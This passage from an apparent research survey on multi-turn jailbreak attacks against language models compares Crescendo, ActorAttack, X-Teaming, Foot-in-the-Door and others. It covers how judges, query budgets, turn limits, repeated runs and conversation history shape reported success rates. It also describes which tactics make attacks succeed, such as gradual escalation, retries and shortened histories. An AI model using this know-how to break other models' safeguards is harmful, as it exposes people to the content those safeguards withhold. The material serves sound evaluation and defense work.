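GOAT has no in-loop judge and always runs for ten turns, while Crescendo stops when its in-loop judge reports a success. Averaged over five target models on HarmBench, GOAT succeeded on 17.6% of requests when only the last reply counted and 63.0% when any reply counted. Crescendo's rates under the same two rules were 42.8% and 47.9%, so which attack ranks higher depends on the rule.

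The turn limit can also reverse a ranking. On AdvBench, SEMA-Auto, which usually stops after about three turns, beat its predecessor SEMA by 82.6% to 74.5% when the judge scored only the last reply. SEMA, which follows a fixed plan of seven turns, led by 88.6% to 87.0% when success in any of the first ten replies counted. With both attacks cut to their first three turns, SEMA-Auto led again, by 85.1% to 82.2%. A limit can also cut off the turn that requests the answer. Jigsaw Puzzle makes that request only at the end of a conversation of about 11 turns, and its success rate against GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 61.6% to 28.9% when the judge scored only the first ten replies.

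Feng and colleagues prefer to score the last reply. They argue that the any-turn rule gives a multi-turn attack several tries, so a fair comparison would give a single-turn attack several tries too. They accept that a later refusal can't take back a harmful reply. That point matters more to anyone who wants to know how exposed a model is. Foot-in-the-Door, for example, ended on an unsuccessful reply in 26.5% to 37.5% of the runs in which it had obtained a successful one, depending on the benchmark and judge.

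To measure how quickly an attack succeeds, the judge has to score every reply, because the first success may come before the last turn. If the judge scores only the last reply of a static attack, the measured number of turns is just the length of the plan.

### Turns, time and tokens

Attacks that use fewer turns aren't reliably faster. Feng and colleagues timed ten attacks against GPT-oss-120B on 159 HarmBench requests, using the same hardware each time. The table gives their figures for the five attacks in MT-JailBench. The last two columns combine the averages with success rates from the same paper and are approximate.

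| Attack | Mean turns | Total time | ASR | Turns per success | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 2.1 (kept turns only) | 2.3 hours | 6.9% | 30 | 13 |
| ActorAttack | 5.0 | 1.1 hours | 22.4% | 22 | 1.9 |
| Crescendo | 5.7 | 2.1 hours | 47.2% | 12 | 1.7 |
| X-Teaming | 5.7 | 38 minutes | 17.0% | 34 | 1.4 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 10.0 | 2.6 hours | 16.4% | 61 | 6.0 |

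Chain of Attack uses the fewest turns but takes the most time per success. X-Teaming needs nearly three times as many turns per success as Crescendo but slightly less time. The times are also an imperfect measure, because the speed of a commercial API varies with demand. Feng and colleagues ran the target on their own machines for this reason, but all five attacks still call commercial models to write messages or judge replies. Foot-in-the-Door makes at least 33 such calls per run, in addition to its messages to the target.

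Tokens are closer to what an attack costs in money. If each message has m tokens and each reply has a, a run of T turns uses

T·m + (m + a)·T(T − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term is the cost of rereading the conversation. With messages of 100 tokens and replies of 400, as before, the first turn takes 100 input tokens and the fifth takes 2,100. Attack A uses 323,500 input tokens in total and B uses 330,500, even though B takes 15 fewer turns, because more of B's runs reach the last two turns. Per success, that is about 5,400 tokens for A and 7,500 for B. These figures leave out the output tokens and everything that the attacker model and the judge consume. They also ignore the discounts that some providers give for text the model has already processed.

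### Repeated runs

An attacker can also start again. If every request had the same chance p of success in each run, and the runs were independent, k runs would give

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 10%, ten runs would succeed on 65% of requests. If instead 10 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 90 never do, ten runs succeed on only 10% of requests, the same as a single run. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Novikova and colleagues tested their attack against GPT-4o, and it succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests in one run and 42.2% in five. The formula would have predicted 75% for five runs.

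The formula overestimates whenever requests differ in difficulty, because extra tries add little for a request that already succeeds most of the time. Estimating a separate rate for each request, applying the formula to each and averaging the results tends to underestimate when there are few tries. A request that succeeds once in 500 tries on average has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100. Its estimated rate is then zero, so it adds nothing to the prediction for 1,000 tries, although it has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in that many.

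SABER, a method by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoids both errors by modeling how difficulty varies across the benchmark. It assumes that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It chooses the parameters that best explain how many successes each request had in n tries. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low rate, not a rate of zero. For a large number of tries N, the model gives

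ASR@N ≈ 1 − c·N^(−α),

where c depends on α and β. The share of requests that resist every try shrinks as a power of N, and α sets the speed. The value of α depends mostly on the hardest requests, because they are the only ones left after many tries.

The most accurate version in most of the tests starts from the success rate actually measured at n tries:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

If ten tries succeed on 60% of requests, the equation predicts that 100 tries will succeed on 84% when α is 0.4 and 75% when α is 0.2. A larger α means faster growth, although one sentence in the paper has this reversed. Solving the equation for N shows that reaching 90% with α at 0.4 would take about 320 tries.

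The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request formula. In one case, SABER predicted 74.3%, the request-by-request formula predicted 63.4%, and the true figure was 75.2%. Predicting ASR for a smaller number of tries can require far less data. In another case, SABER used ten tries to predict 93.1% at 50 tries, and the true figure was 93.3%. Fitting SABER to 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

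The ranking of attacks changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization started behind a trained attacker called ADV-LLM but overtook it within 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. An attack that looks weak when each request is tried once may therefore be the better choice for someone who can try many times.

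All three attacks in those tests were single-turn. The SEMA-Auto paper applies SABER to multi-turn attacks by treating each whole conversation as one try, and extends its curves from ten measured runs to an estimated 50. This extrapolation is reasonable if the runs are independent. It would not work for an attack that adapts based on earlier runs, because its chance of success changes between runs. It also would not work if each turn counted as a try, because turns depend on one another. Each estimate applies to only one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests, and a judge's occasional false positives accumulate over many tries as real successes do.

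### What a speed claim should state

Most of the measures above follow from one short list of numbers, the successes at each turn. A paper that publishes this list lets readers calculate the rest and compare attacks at whichever limit they choose. To be comparable, a claim that an attack is fast needs at least the following:

- the number of requests, and the number of first successes at each turn, with failed runs included in the total
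- the limits on turns, retries, restarts and total queries to the target, and how many of those queries the attack actually used
- whether deleted messages count as turns
- which judge scored the replies, and whether it scored all of them or only the last
- the number of runs per request, and whether later runs used anything learned from earlier ones
- the tokens used by the target, and separately by the attacker model and any in-loop judge

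The limits in the second item are close to those Zhang and colleagues fix in MT-JailBench. MT-JailBench found that ASR partly measures how much searching an attack is allowed to do. Apart from the judge's name and the token counts, the results for attack A can be reported in two sentences: "In one run on each of 100 requests, with a limit of five turns and no retries or deletions, the attack first succeeded at turn one on 10 requests, turn two on 20, turn three on 15, turn four on 10 and turn five on 5. The judge scored every reply, and the attack sent 360 queries to the target."

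## Why published success rates disagree

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ by a factor of ten. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *ICON* that ActorAttack succeeded on 95.5% of requests against GPT-4o. They ran it as a baseline for their own attack, which chooses a conversational setting to suit each request. In MT-JailBench, ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o is 64.8% with a large budget, 30.8% with a small one, and 19.5% with a small budget and a stricter test of success. Feng and colleagues measured 9.0%, and Novikova and colleagues 7.8%.

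| ASR | Source | Requests | Judge and threshold | Budget per request | Conversations per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | Lin and colleagues | 200, from three benchmarks | GPT-4o; StrongREJECT score of at least 0.25 | Limit not stated; 36.2 queries on average | Not stated |
| 64.8% | Zhang and colleagues | 159, from HarmBench | GPT-4o; five-point scale, cut-off not stated | 50 queries | Up to five |
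| 30.8% | Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same | 10 queries | One |
| 19.5% | Zhang and colleagues | Same | Three GPT-4o judges, which must all agree | 10 queries | One |
| 9.0% | Feng and colleagues | 159, from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier; yes or no, last reply only | Five turns, no retries | One |
| 7.8% | Novikova and colleagues | HarmBench | CompassJudge-32B; yes or no | 20 queries | One |

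Chance can't explain gaps this large. With 159 requests, random variation would move a rate of 30% by about seven points either way.

Some of the gaps have a known cause because one team changed one condition at a time. Zhang and colleagues ran ActorAttack on the same requests with both budgets, and its success rate was 64.8% with the larger budget and 30.8% with the smaller one. Under the stricter test, the rates were 43.4% and 19.5%. The smaller budget therefore removes slightly more than half of ActorAttack's successes under either test, and the stricter test removes about a third under either budget.

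The other gaps are harder to explain. The tests that produced 95.5% and 64.8% used different requests, different judges and probably different budgets. Only about a tenth of Lin and colleagues' requests come from HarmBench, and their set includes requests for unauthorized professional advice, which models may refuse less often than other requests. In their efficiency test, ActorAttack needed nearly 70 queries to reach an 85% success rate, more than even MT-JailBench's large budget allows.

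The tests that produced the 19.5% and 9.0% success rates used the same benchmark and five-turn limit, but different judges and attacker models. Feng and colleagues also switched off the option that lets ActorAttack rewrite messages in response to the target. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the attacker model, the system prompt and the chat format all affect success rates. However, the attacker model made little difference in Novikova and colleagues' tests, where replacing a large Mistral model with a smaller one lowered ActorAttack's rate only from 7.8% to 6.7%.

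### The effect of the budget

Zhang and colleagues tested each of their five attacks under two budgets, both with a limit of five turns per conversation. The large budget allowed up to 50 queries per request and followed the settings in each attack's original paper. The small one allowed up to 10 queries per request, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. In the table below, "own judge" means the judge included in their version of each attack.

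| Target and attack | Own judge, 50 queries | Own judge, 10 queries | All three judges, 50 queries | All three judges, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
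| **GPT-5** | | | | |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| ActorAttack | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

The smaller budget hurt attacks that rely on having alternatives the most. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% when it had one plan instead of ten, and ActorAttack's fell from 35.2% to 15.1% when it had one actor instead of five. Chain of Attack can go back and rewrite until its queries run out, and its rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. X-Teaming lost 18% of its successes on GPT-4o but 44% on GPT-5, presumably because a first plan fails more often against a more resistant target.

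Crescendo's success rate barely changed with the large budget. On GPT-5 it went from 24.1% to 24.8%, and the five-point gain on GPT-4o is only eight requests, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently. However, the large budget only increased its retries per turn from three to ten, and it still had just one conversation per request. Crescendo's inventors had run it ten times per request. In a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, repeated runs with Crescendo's message generation did raise the success rate, mostly within the first few runs, so Crescendo probably benefits from restarts as the other attacks do.

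### Partial answers and permissive judges

Judges mostly agree about flat refusals and complete answers, but multi-turn attacks produce many replies that fall between the two. The target may decline the final request after giving useful information earlier, answer only part of the request, or discuss the subject only in general terms. The judge's instructions determine whether these replies count as successes.

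The three judges in MT-JailBench all run on GPT-4o, so any disagreement between them comes mainly from their instructions. The five-point judge, adapted from ActorAttack and X-Teaming, gives a 2 for general information or a warning, a 4 for prohibited content that doesn't directly fulfill the request, and a 5 for full compliance. Foot-in-the-Door's judge answers yes or no. A yes requires specific harmful details, whether or not a disclaimer comes with them. Chain of Attack's judge also answers yes or no, but its instructions are inconsistent. They require a comprehensive answer, yet they include an example in which a reply counts as a success when it apologizes, declines, and then offers something on the topic.

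When all three judges had to agree, Foot-in-the-Door's rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% and Chain of Attack's from 92.5% to 49.1%. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, partly because Crescendo, like ActorAttack and X-Teaming, already used the five-point judge, the strictest of the three, so their rates had less room to fall.

Zhang and colleagues also applied each judge separately. The two yes-or-no judges usually gave similar rates, but Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was less than half as high under Chain of Attack's judge as under its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for a particular attack may overfit to it. The stopping rule may also contribute, because each attack ends when its own judge records a success. Foot-in-the-Door therefore did not continue toward a reply that the other judges would accept. The 17.6% figure is a fair check on the successes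 recorded by Foot-in-the-Door's own judge, but it may underestimate what the attack could achieve if a stricter judge decided when to stop.

A judge can also be lenient toward one attack and not another. Feng and colleagues scored each attack's final replies with three judges. On GPT-4o, ActorAttack succeeded on 3.8% of requests according to a classifier based on GPT-4o mini, 9.0% according to HarmBench's classifier, and 53.8% according to Qwen3 Guard, a moderation model. FlipAttack, a single-turn attack that scrambles the text of the request, scored between 33.3% and 35.2% with all three. ActorAttack therefore ranks above FlipAttack only when Qwen3 Guard is the judge.

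This is probably because Qwen3 Guard checks only whether a reply is unsafe, while the other two judges also require it to fulfill the request. ActorAttack's questions are about people and things connected with the request, so they may often elicit unsafe material that doesn't fulfill the original request. The target matters too. Against Llama-3.1-8B, FlipAttack's success rate was 0.6% with the strictest judge and 60.4% with Qwen3 Guard.

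A simple formula describes these effects. Let α be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, the measured rate is

α·s + (1 − α)·f.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a weaker attack can score higher than a stronger one whenever the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose attack C really succeeds on 40% of requests and attack D on 25%. If the judge accepts 70% of C's successes and 5% of its failures, C's measured success rate is 31%. If the judge accepts 95% of D's successes and 25% of its failures, D's measured rate is 42.5%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to target models, with an example in which two equally vulnerable models have measured rates of 46% and 60%.

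So using the same judge throughout a study doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. To correct for the judge's errors, researchers would need to hand-label a sample of replies for each combination of attack and target, and estimate s and f from those labels.

### The StrongREJECT score

Lin and colleagues measured success with StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024. Its inventors, Souly and colleagues, had argued that unreliable judges inflate published success rates. The judge, here GPT-4o, decides whether the target refused (1 for yes, 0 for no), then rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The standard formula combines the three:

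score = (1 − refused) × (convincing + specific − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and a reply with top marks on both scales scores 1. The score is meant to separate harmful answers that are useful from replies in which the target agrees to help but provides little of value.

Lin and colleagues turn the score into a success rate by counting any reply that scores at least 0.25 as a success. A reply rated 2 out of 5 on both scales scores exactly 0.25, although a 2 for convincingness means "somewhat unconvincing". The cut-off comes from M2S, a 2025 paper by Ha and colleagues on converting multi-turn jailbreaks to single messages. They chose the value that best matched human experts' verdicts, using a measure that balances missed successes against false ones. The best value depends on the mix of replies, so a cut-off that worked for their data may not suit a different set of attacks.

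The low cut-off explains only part of ActorAttack's 95.5% success rate. The attack's average score on GPT-4o, counting failures, was 0.79. If a share p of the requests scored 0.5 or more, the average could be at most p + 0.5 × (1 − p), so p must have been at least 58%. Doubling the cut-off to 0.5 would therefore still have left the success rate far above the 9.0% that Feng and colleagues found.

Average scores can also rank attacks differently from success rates. On GPT-4o, ActorAttack had a slightly higher success rate than X-Teaming (95.5% against 94.0%) but a lower average score (0.79 against 0.895). On GPT-5.1, ICON had a higher success rate than ActorAttack (96.5% against 95.0%) but a lower average score (0.784 against 0.865). When nearly every request passes the cut-off, it is hard to tell from the success rate which attack gets the more harmful answers.

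### Stopping at the first favorable verdict

If an attack stops the first time its in-loop judge declares success, an inconsistent judge will cause some failures to be counted as successes. Feng and colleagues tested for this by taking replies that the in-loop judges of Crescendo and X-Teaming had marked as successes and giving each one to the same judge again, with the same instructions and settings. Both judges ran on GPT-4o. Crescendo's judge accepted 82.8% of the replies the second time, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. Crescendo's judge scores replies from 0 to 100 and stops the run at 80 or above. When its second score fell below 80, it was 0 in 71.0% of cases.

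These percentages measure the judge's agreement with itself, not its accuracy. A reply that the judge accepted once and then rejected may have been a real success, and a judge can repeat the same mistake. We therefore can't read directly from these percentages how much the success rates are inflated.

An invented example shows how large the inflation could be. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being a real success, independently of the others, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 3% of failures. With a limit of ten turns, the attack's reported success rate would be 53%, but only 33% of runs would stop on a real success. Against a more resistant target, where each reply has a 1% chance, the reported rate would be 33% and the real rate 8%. The inflation is proportionally worse on resistant targets because real successes are rarer while the judge accepts the same share of failures.

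The remedy is to have a separate judge score the final reply again, as Feng and colleagues did for most attacks. The exceptions were two trained attackers, TRACE and TROJail. HarmBench's classifier was their in-loop judge and also produced the main HarmBench results. The classifier based on GPT-4o mini accepted only 61.6% of the runs that TRACE had ended as successes and 51.6% of TROJail's. This gap probably reflects different standards more than random variation. Running the same judge again would catch some random errors, but it wouldn't reveal a difference in standards.

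### Rankings under controlled conditions

With the small budget and all three judges in agreement, Zhang and colleagues found that Crescendo had the highest success rate on GPT-4o, at 67.3%, followed by X-Teaming at 59.8%. Crescendo also led on two Llama 3 models. On GPT-5, X-Teaming led by 25.2% to 18.3%, a difference of only 11 requests. Foot-in-the-Door came last on both GPT models, although it had ranked third on GPT-4o and second on GPT-5 with its original settings and judge.

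Other teams' results partly agree. On the same 159 requests, Feng and colleagues also found that X-Teaming and Crescendo had the highest success rates against GPT-4o, at 52.8% and 43.4%, while none of the other three attacks exceeded 17.0%. But Novikova and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded on 4.4% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, below ActorAttack's 7.8%.

The percentages in that last test fit a set of 90 requests, which would put Crescendo and ActorAttack only three requests apart, so their order is uncertain. The gap between 4.4% and 67.3% is far too large to be chance. The budget doesn't explain it either, since Novikova and colleagues allowed 20 queries per run, twice as many as MT-JailBench's small budget. The cause must be some combination of the judge, the attacker model, the requests chosen and how each team rebuilt the attack. Controlled conditions make comparisons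 within a study fairer, but they don't make its percentages comparable with another study's.

One objection to the small budget is that a real attacker can keep starting new conversations until one works. Cost and the risk of losing accounts do limit attackers, but nothing suggests that they limit them to ten queries. Success rates with a large budget show whether a model gives way to a persistent attacker, while rates with a small budget show which attack makes the best use of its queries. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction and describe MT-JailBench as a tool for comparing attacks, not as an absolute measure of safety.

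The same objection doesn't justify a permissive judge, because an attacker gains nothing from a useless reply that a judge accepts. The MT-JailBench figures with the large budget and all three judges are therefore the most relevant for estimating how exposed a model is. X-Teaming has the highest success rate on both models in that setting, with 72.6% on GPT-4o and 37.7% on GPT-5. ActorAttack is second on GPT-5 at 25.8%, though it comes fourth on that model with the small budget.

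Even these figures may underestimate the risk. A person could combine several partial answers that a strict judge would not count as successes on their own, and an attacker who can try all five attacks needs only one to work.

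## How much of the conversation an attack needs

A multi-turn attack could beat a single message just by giving the attacker more chances to get a useful reply, even if no turn prepares for the next. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes another automated attack, reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. Five independent messages, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That estimate is too high, because some requests fail every time, but the two reported figures still can't show whether the turns add anything beyond extra tries.

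A fair test would compare a conversation of several turns with the same number of messages sent in separate conversations. The closest test so far is the one by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, described earlier, in which Foot-in-the-Door far outperformed persistent rewording. This result suggests that context matters more than repetition, although the refusals that built up during the rewording may have made further refusals more likely.

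### Evidence that context builds up

The simplest evidence comes from sending the same message with and without the earlier conversation. In the Llama 2 conversation about swearing described earlier, Russinovich and colleagues estimated that the model would comply with the second message 36.2% of the time when it was sent alone and 99.99% of the time when it followed the first. Extra tries can't explain the difference, because both estimates are for a single try. In a longer conversation, they added the earlier sentences one by one and found that the fourth raised the chance of compliance the most. When they left that sentence out, the chance still rose to 100%, so the conversation as a whole mattered more than any single part.

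*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found a matching change inside the model. When the researchers gave the model only the last message of a Crescendo attack, its internal activity formed a distinct cluster. When they gave it the full conversation, its activity during the harmful reply was closer to the pattern for harmless text than for harmful text. The researchers suggest that Crescendo may work because no single turn contains enough explicit harm to move the model out of its "benign" region.

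In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, Du, Mo and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input as it writes. They ran 100 five-turn jailbreak conversations on Llama-2-7B, and 22 succeeded. While writing its fifth reply, the model gave less attention to the attacker's final message in the successful conversations than in the failed ones, a difference far too large to be chance. It gave almost no attention to the attacker's middle messages and more to its own earlier replies. Du and colleagues suggest that a long history draws attention away from the words that would normally trigger a refusal.

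The cause could also run the other way. Du and colleagues measured attention while the model was writing its answer, and a model that is already refusing may attend more to the harmful words because it is refusing. Failed conversations may also contain more short refusals, which would leave less earlier text to draw attention away from the final message. They then built an attack that searches for histories that lower attention to the final message. It succeeded on 63.4% of AdvBench requests on average across three models, compared with 48.2% for PAIR. But the attack also adds false replies to the history, in which the target appears to have complied already, so lower attention may not be why it worked.

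*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares success rates by number of turns. Its benchmark has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful requests. For each length, the researchers had ADV-LLM, a trained single-turn attacker, write single messages for the same requests. With one try each, the conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

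This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of using multiple turns. Different models wrote the conversations and the single messages. The generated conversations also had to succeed in at least 75% of trials, across several targets and judges, to enter the benchmark, whereas ADV-LLM wrote the single messages specially for the comparison. In some of the five categories with the lowest single-message rates, those rates will have been low by chance, which inflates the apparent gain.

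A smaller test by Song and colleagues used 50 new requests and three target models. On average, the original single-turn requests succeeded 10.0% of the time, conversations of two to six turns 17.5%, and conversations of seven to ten turns 16.5%. A short conversation therefore worked better than a single message, but adding more turns did not help further. The conversation generator had learned mostly from conversations of up to six turns, and its longer ones strayed further from the original request, so a better generator might have benefited more from the extra length.

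### When each message comes

The order of an attacker's messages seems to matter, which suggests that turns are more than extra tries. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a safety classifier to label each attacker message as safe, controversial or unsafe, and compared successful and failed conversations of the same length. Successful ones usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. In successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier labelled 14% of first messages and 80% of fifth messages as unsafe. For gpt-oss-20b, a more resistant model, the figures were 2% and 46%.

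Failed conversations tended to go wrong in one of two ways. In some, the attacker revealed its purpose too early, which He and colleagues call premature exposure. In others, it was still sending harmless messages near the end, which they call harmfulness drift. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

These comparisons are between runs that had already succeeded or failed, so they don't prove that the timing made the difference. A refusal can push an attacker that reads the replies toward safer messages, as He and colleagues note, in which case the failure partly causes the drift. The earlier comparison of question sequences by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues is stronger evidence because it deliberately varied the order. A steady rise in harmfulness worked much better than a random order.

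### Evidence for more tries

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, a 2025 paper by Yang, Lee and colleagues, argues that extra turns are mostly extra tries. As He and colleagues summarize it, multi-turn attacks that make the request directly often gain little more than repeating a single-turn attack would, and multi-turn tests give the judge more chances to make mistakes. The argument may not apply to attacks such as Crescendo, which delay the harmful request until earlier turns have prepared for it.

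Repetition alone has a large effect on the success rate. Song and colleagues ran each scripted conversation up to ten times without changing the attacker's messages, so any gain came from chance variation. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama Guard as the judge, the success rate rose from 68.2% with one run to 93.8% with ten. Against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a GPT judge, it rose from 26.6% to 77.9%.

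Some of that variation may come from the judge. Song and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller sample and set the target's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so the target should have given nearly the same replies every time. The success rate against Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 58.8% with one run to 89.9% with ten. Small computational differences can change a reply even at this setting, but inconsistent verdicts from the judge would also make the success rate rise with more runs.

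In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack needs separate turns. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), combines the attacker's messages from a finished conversation into one message and leaves out the target's replies. They applied it to the 537 successful conversations that human red teamers produced in the study by Li, Han and colleagues. M2S has three fixed formats. The results below use the StrongREJECT cut-off of 0.25 discussed earlier.

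| Target | Original conversation | Each format alone | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%, 81.4%, 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2%, 62.6%, 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8%, 87.5%, 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%, 87.3%, 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's main claim, that single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points, relies on the last column, which gives the single-message attack three tries and the conversation one. With one try each, the results were mixed, and on Llama-3-70B every format did worse than the conversation. Averaged over all formats and targets, a single message succeeded 78.5% of the time and a conversation 76.8%.

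A single message can still do about as well as the conversation it came from. The single messages were also 60% shorter than the conversations, which include the target's replies. But the original conversations were at a disadvantage because the red teamers had written them while attacking other models, so their messages responded to replies that these four targets might not give.

The single messages also did worse than the original conversations on two measures other than success rate. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations received the highest possible StrongREJECT score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% for the three single-message formats. The conversations also got past Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, 66.1% of the time, while each format did so at most 58.5% of the time. This fits the earlier point that a shorter attack reveals more in each message. Some tactics, such as asking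 the model to continue after a refusal, seemed to depend on a real conversation.

M2S keeps the text of every attacker message, so it doesn't test whether the earlier messages were necessary. Testing that requires removing some of them.

### Removing one turn at a time

He and colleagues took completed attacks and removed one earlier turn at a time, both the attacker's message and the target's reply. They kept the final message and had the target answer it again. Removing a turn made successful attacks fail in 47.1% of cases and did not change the outcome in the other 52.9%. It made failed attacks succeed in 5.9% of cases, which suggests that a few turns were making the target less likely to comply.

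This doesn't mean an attacker could leave out half the turns at once. Suppose an attack works only if the target accepts a fictional setting, and two messages each establish that setting. Removing either one makes no difference, but removing both makes the attack fail. He and colleagues also replaced each missing turn with a note saying that a round of dialogue had been omitted, and the target may have reacted to the note. They describe the test as an approximate guide to what each turn contributes.

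### The effective horizon

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took an attack that had already run, dropped its earliest messages, and sent the rest word for word in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages the attack needs to reach its original score again.

Let v(j) be the judge's score at turn j of the original attack, and let v′(j, k) be the score after replaying only the last k messages up to that turn. The effective horizon is

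H(j) = min{k : v′(j, k) ≥ v(j) − ε},

where k runs from 1 to j, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovering the original result. Dividing H(j) by j gives the effective-horizon ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the replay needed every message. If no replay recovers the score, the horizon is undefined.

One five-turn attack in the paper received scores of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 means success. Replaying the fifth message alone scored 4, and replaying the fourth and fifth together scored 5. With ε, the accepted drop in score, set to 0, the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. If ε had been one point, the horizon would have been 1, so the result depends on the judge's scale and the choice of ε.

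Wei and colleagues measured the ratio for successful attacks by X-Teaming and TROJail, a trained attacker, using 200 WildJailbreak requests and a limit of five turns. For two-turn attacks, the ratio averaged 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. With two turns, the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, so about 54% of these X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks worked with the last message alone. For longer attacks, the ratio averaged about 0.5 to 0.6.

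Few of the X-Teaming attacks in that sample succeeded at the fifth turn, so Wei and colleagues ran 1,500 requests to collect more. This gave 111 successful five-turn attacks with an average ratio of 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five. Unsuccessful attacks showed the same pattern. Among those whose highest score was 4, the average ratio was 0.73 when they reached it at turn two and 0.53 when they reached it at turn five.

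The average may understate how much history an attack needs, because measuring the horizon gives short replays several chances to succeed by luck. Suppose every replay had a 20% chance of recovering the score, however many messages it contained. About two-thirds of five-turn attacks would then have at least one successful replay, and the average ratio among them would be 0.51, the same as the measured figure. The average alone therefore can't rule out luck. It would help to repeat each replay several times, as Wei and colleagues suggest for future work, and to know how many attacks had no successful replay.

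### Continuing from a shorter history

If the early messages are unnecessary, an attacker might do better without them. Wei and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests and six target models. Each attack ran for five turns, and failed attacks got up to five more. The extra turns started from one of three places: the end of the full conversation, the highest-scoring turn, or that turn with only the messages in its effective horizon kept. The table gives X-Teaming's success rates.

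| Target | After five turns | Continued from full history | Continued from best point | Continued from best point, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.1% | 33.9% |
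| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| **Average gain** | | **8.8 points** | **10.5 points** | **17.4 points** |

Going back to the best point added little, but shortening the history as well nearly doubled the gain from the extra turns. With ActorBreaker, the later name for ActorAttack, the average gain was 14.2 points from either the full history or the best point, and 19.2 from the shortened history. The shortened history gave the largest gain for every combination of attack and target.

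Wei and colleagues conclude that unnecessary history can hinder the attack. This is plausible because an earlier refusal or change of subject stays in the conversation and can influence later replies. However, the shortened conversations also contained new replies, which the attack had kept because they reached the required score, so part of the advantage may come from this selection. A useful control would be to replay the full history several times and continue from the best result.

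The three methods had the same number of extra turns but sent different numbers of queries, because finding the effective horizon requires replays. For each request that needed more turns, ActorBreaker sent an average of 8.6 queries with the shortened history and 6.1 with the full one. X-Teaming sent slightly fewer with the shortened history, 16.3 against 17.1, because succeeding sooner saved more queries than the replays added.

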